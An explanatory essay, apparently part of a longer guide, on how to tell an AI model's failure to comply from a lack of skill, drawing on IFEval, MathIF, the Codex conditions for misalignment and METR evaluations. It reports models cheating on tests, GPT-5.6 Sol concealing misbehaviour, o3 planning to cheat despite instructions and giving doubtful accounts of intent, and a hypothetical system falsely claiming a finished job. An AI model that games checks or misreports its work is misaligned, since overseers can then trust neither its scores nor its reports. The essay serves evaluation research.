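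Since the recorded movements stayed the same, the retraining probably taught the robots little about moving. They could already move in both directions but had not learned to connect the words with the movements. This is a failure to understand the instruction, and a single score for "obedience" would not distinguish it from a refusal to follow it.

The retrained robots did not reliably complete more tasks, and did no better with the carrot ends and towel halves. The descriptions they learned from were mostly about direction and rarely mentioned parts of objects. The experiments also cover only one simulated arm and short tasks.

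### Limits that a program can check

Several tests of language models use requirements that a program can check. IFEval, for example, checks the length of a response, its format and whether it contains certain words. Most of these requirements take little skill to meet, so a model that breaks one has probably failed to comply. Some take more skill, such as writing two statements for every question.

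Leading models did well on IFEval, a popular test, in mid-2025. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote a harder test, IFBench. The reported scores are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of how well the newest models do.

Neither test is designed to measure whether a model can do difficult work while keeping to limits. A third, MathIF, adds limits to mathematics problems, so researchers can score the answer separately from whether the model kept to the limits. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* reports that MathIF's developers found that models with stronger mathematical reasoning did not necessarily keep to the limits better, and that some solved the problem but broke the limit.

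Scoring both the correctness of the answer and whether it keeps to the limit makes single responses easier to interpret. A wrong answer that keeps to the limit suggests a lack of skill, and a right answer that breaks it suggests a failure to comply. If the answer is wrong and also breaks the limit, the cause is less clear, because difficulty with the mathematics may have led the model to break the limit.

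### Two conditions for calling a model misaligned

All these tests rely on researchers knowing what the model can do. OpenAI made this requirement explicit in 2021, when it introduced Codex, an early model for writing programs. Its researchers set out when a model's failure counts as misalignment with the user's intentions. The model produces one output when the user would have preferred another, and two conditions hold:

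- The model is capable of producing the output the user would have preferred.
- The model is capable of telling situations where the user wants that output from situations where the user wants the other.

The first condition rules out a lack of skill, and the second rules out a misunderstanding. Both concern what the model can do, so a researcher can test them without first deciding what "trying", the key word in Christiano's definition, means for a model.

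A model can count as having a capability that it doesn't normally show. A different prompt or a small amount of extra training might bring it out. For example, when an instruction asked for wrong answers, Clymer and colleagues' judge of programming answers often rejected them, but further training showed that the model could tell the responses apart.

OpenAI's researchers used the conditions to interpret an experiment in which they gave Codex programming problems and existing code that sometimes contained subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse programs after buggy code than after correct code, so it was capable of better work than it produced. Telling it to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap, and the gap was wider for larger models.

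Codex had learned to continue text the way similar text usually continues, and programmers who make one mistake tend to make others. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because developers train current models to follow instructions and Codex had no such training. But it shows how researchers can establish the first condition by finding a version of the same task on which the model does better.

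A test of whether an AI has the skill to do a task needs to use the whole task. Codex could carry out simple steps such as converting text to lower case, but when a request chained several of these together, each extra step cut its success rate by a factor of two or three. One request included subtracting 4 from two numbers, x and w, as part of a longer calculation, but Codex subtracted 4 only from x. A user might think it had ignored half of the sentence. Codex could clearly subtract 4 from a number, but that doesn't show that it could keep track of every step at once.

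### When nobody knows what the model could have done

On hard tasks, researchers often can't establish that a model has the skill to do what was asked. Suppose a mathematician asks for a proof of an open conjecture and the model returns a proof of a special case. It may have stopped early, or the special case may be the best it can do. The mathematician can run it again with a different prompt and more time. If one run in a hundred produces a full proof that Lean accepts, the model had some ability to find it. But failed runs can't show that the model lacks the skill, however many there are, because the prompts may have been poor or the model may be holding back.

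This works for the mathematician only because a machine can recognise a full proof. The tenant can ask a hundred times for his list of expensive clauses, but he won't know which list, if any, is complete. He also can't say what the model should have found, so he can't apply the first condition to completeness.

A user can more easily tell a failure to comply from a lack of skill when he has told the model not to do something. If he asked the model not to give advice and its list ends with advice, the model could have complied by stopping earlier. Leaving something out rarely takes skill, so the model is usually able to obey a prohibition, even in a task that no person can do. The main exception is a long task, in which the model may lose track of what it was told not to do.

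### When cheating changes the measured skill

Researchers also measure skill from a model's results, which are misleading if the model breaks the rules of the test. METR had this problem in 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The results differed greatly depending on which of three ways METR treated the runs with cheating.

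| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving these runs out avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model.

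METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

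Here, a failure to comply made it impossible to measure skill, whereas the two-instruction test showed that a high skill score can hide a failure to comply. A better estimate would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the same tasks, so that the model has to do the work or fail. Even then, someone has to recognise every run in which it cheated, which METR has found can take knowledge of the field.

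### Whether the model knew

The second condition, that the model can tell what the user wants, seems easier to test, because a person can ask the model. In 2025, after OpenAI's o3 had produced a plan to cheat on a task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

The answers are good evidence that o3 could recognise the problem. They are weaker evidence that it had the problem in mind when it made the plan, because asking about the user's intention may itself suggest that something is wrong. Asking the same question about an honest plan would help to check this. If o3 also says "no" about the honest plan, its answers are weak evidence for either claim.

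On some other tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted. We can't tell from its answers alone whether it misunderstood those tasks or the answers were false.

METR had other evidence that o3 understood. It added instructions to one task, such as to solve it in the intended way or not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. When told that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, though METR thought the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived.

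People's behaviour on the same tasks also helps to rule out unclear instructions as the cause of a failure. METR paid people according to their scores, so they too had a reason to cheat, but it knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. If competent people keep to a request's limits, unclear wording is probably not the reason a model breaks them.

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out its response, can show what it was considering. METR built a tool to search this text for signs of cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier requests to o3. METR read the passages the tool ranked highest and confirmed that they contained reasoning about how to cheat.

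This evidence may not last. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it cheating, it may learn to cheat in ways they don't catch, or to leave out the reasoning that would reveal it. METR made a related point about GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that people had noticed, and said it might worry more about a later model that appeared to behave much better.

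### A forgotten limit or an ignored one

One of METR's tasks allowed only a small set of operations from a programming library. On many runs the models used forbidden operations, and they often got very high scores because the scoring program did not always detect this. METR could not tell from the work or the scores whether the models had learned to break the rule for a better score or had forgotten it, so it left the task out of its count of cheating.

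Whether a model forgot a rule or broke it to raise its score matters to a user because a reminder may be enough to fix forgetting. To tell which happened, a researcher could repeat the rule just before the step where models tend to break it and see whether the violations stop. They could also ask the model at that point which operations it may use, or change the task so that forbidden operations no longer improve the score. After that change, a model that has forgotten the rule should break it about as often as before, while one that breaks it for the score should do so less often.

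None of these tests is conclusive. A model that had ignored the rule might also start following it after a reminder, because it thinks someone is checking. But if the breaches continue after a reminder, and occur mainly when the model benefits from them, forgetting is a poor explanation.

### Questions to ask about a failure

Someone with a failed response can work through the possible causes in the following order, starting with those that are cheapest to check.

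1. Which requirement did the response fail to meet? "The list is bad" is too vague to diagnose. If nobody available can judge the requirement, they can't yet say that there was a failure.
2. Would a competent person have understood the request? Show a colleague the exact words. If they make the same mistake, reword the request and try again.
3. Did the system have what it needed? A missing file, a broken tool, too little time or a faulty prompt, as in some of AISI's runs, can cause a failure that has nothing to do with skill or compliance.
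4. Can the system meet the requirement in easier conditions? Start a new conversation, ask for that part alone, allow room for working and try several times. A success shows some skill, though perhaps not enough for the whole task. Repeated failure suggests a lack of skill but doesn't prove it.
5. Can the system say what the user wanted? Ask it to judge the failed response and one that complied, without revealing which is which. If it can't tell them apart, it may have misunderstood.
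6. Does a reminder help? Repeat the requirement just before the step where the system went wrong. If that fixes the problem, it had probably lost track of the requirement.
7. Does the system fail mainly when failing pays? Breaking a requirement may save work, raise a score or make the response look better. If the system has the skill, understands the request and still fails mostly in those cases, it probably isn't trying to comply.

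The shop owner can apply these questions to the list that the system only partly cleaned. She finds duplicate entries near the bottom for customers she knows. A friend reads her request as she meant it, and the system had the whole file. When she gives it the last 200 rows in a new conversation, it cleans them correctly. She asks whether cleaning part of a list would meet her request, and it answers no.

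She then runs the whole list again, with a reminder every 500 rows to continue to the end. If the system finishes, it probably lost track of the job the first time, and she can give it smaller batches in future. If it stops early again and says it has finished, she has good reason to think it isn't trying to do what she asked.

But she can object to the report without knowing the cause. If the log shows that the system never opened the later rows, its claim to have cleaned the whole list was false, whether it forgot them, skipped them or couldn't process them.
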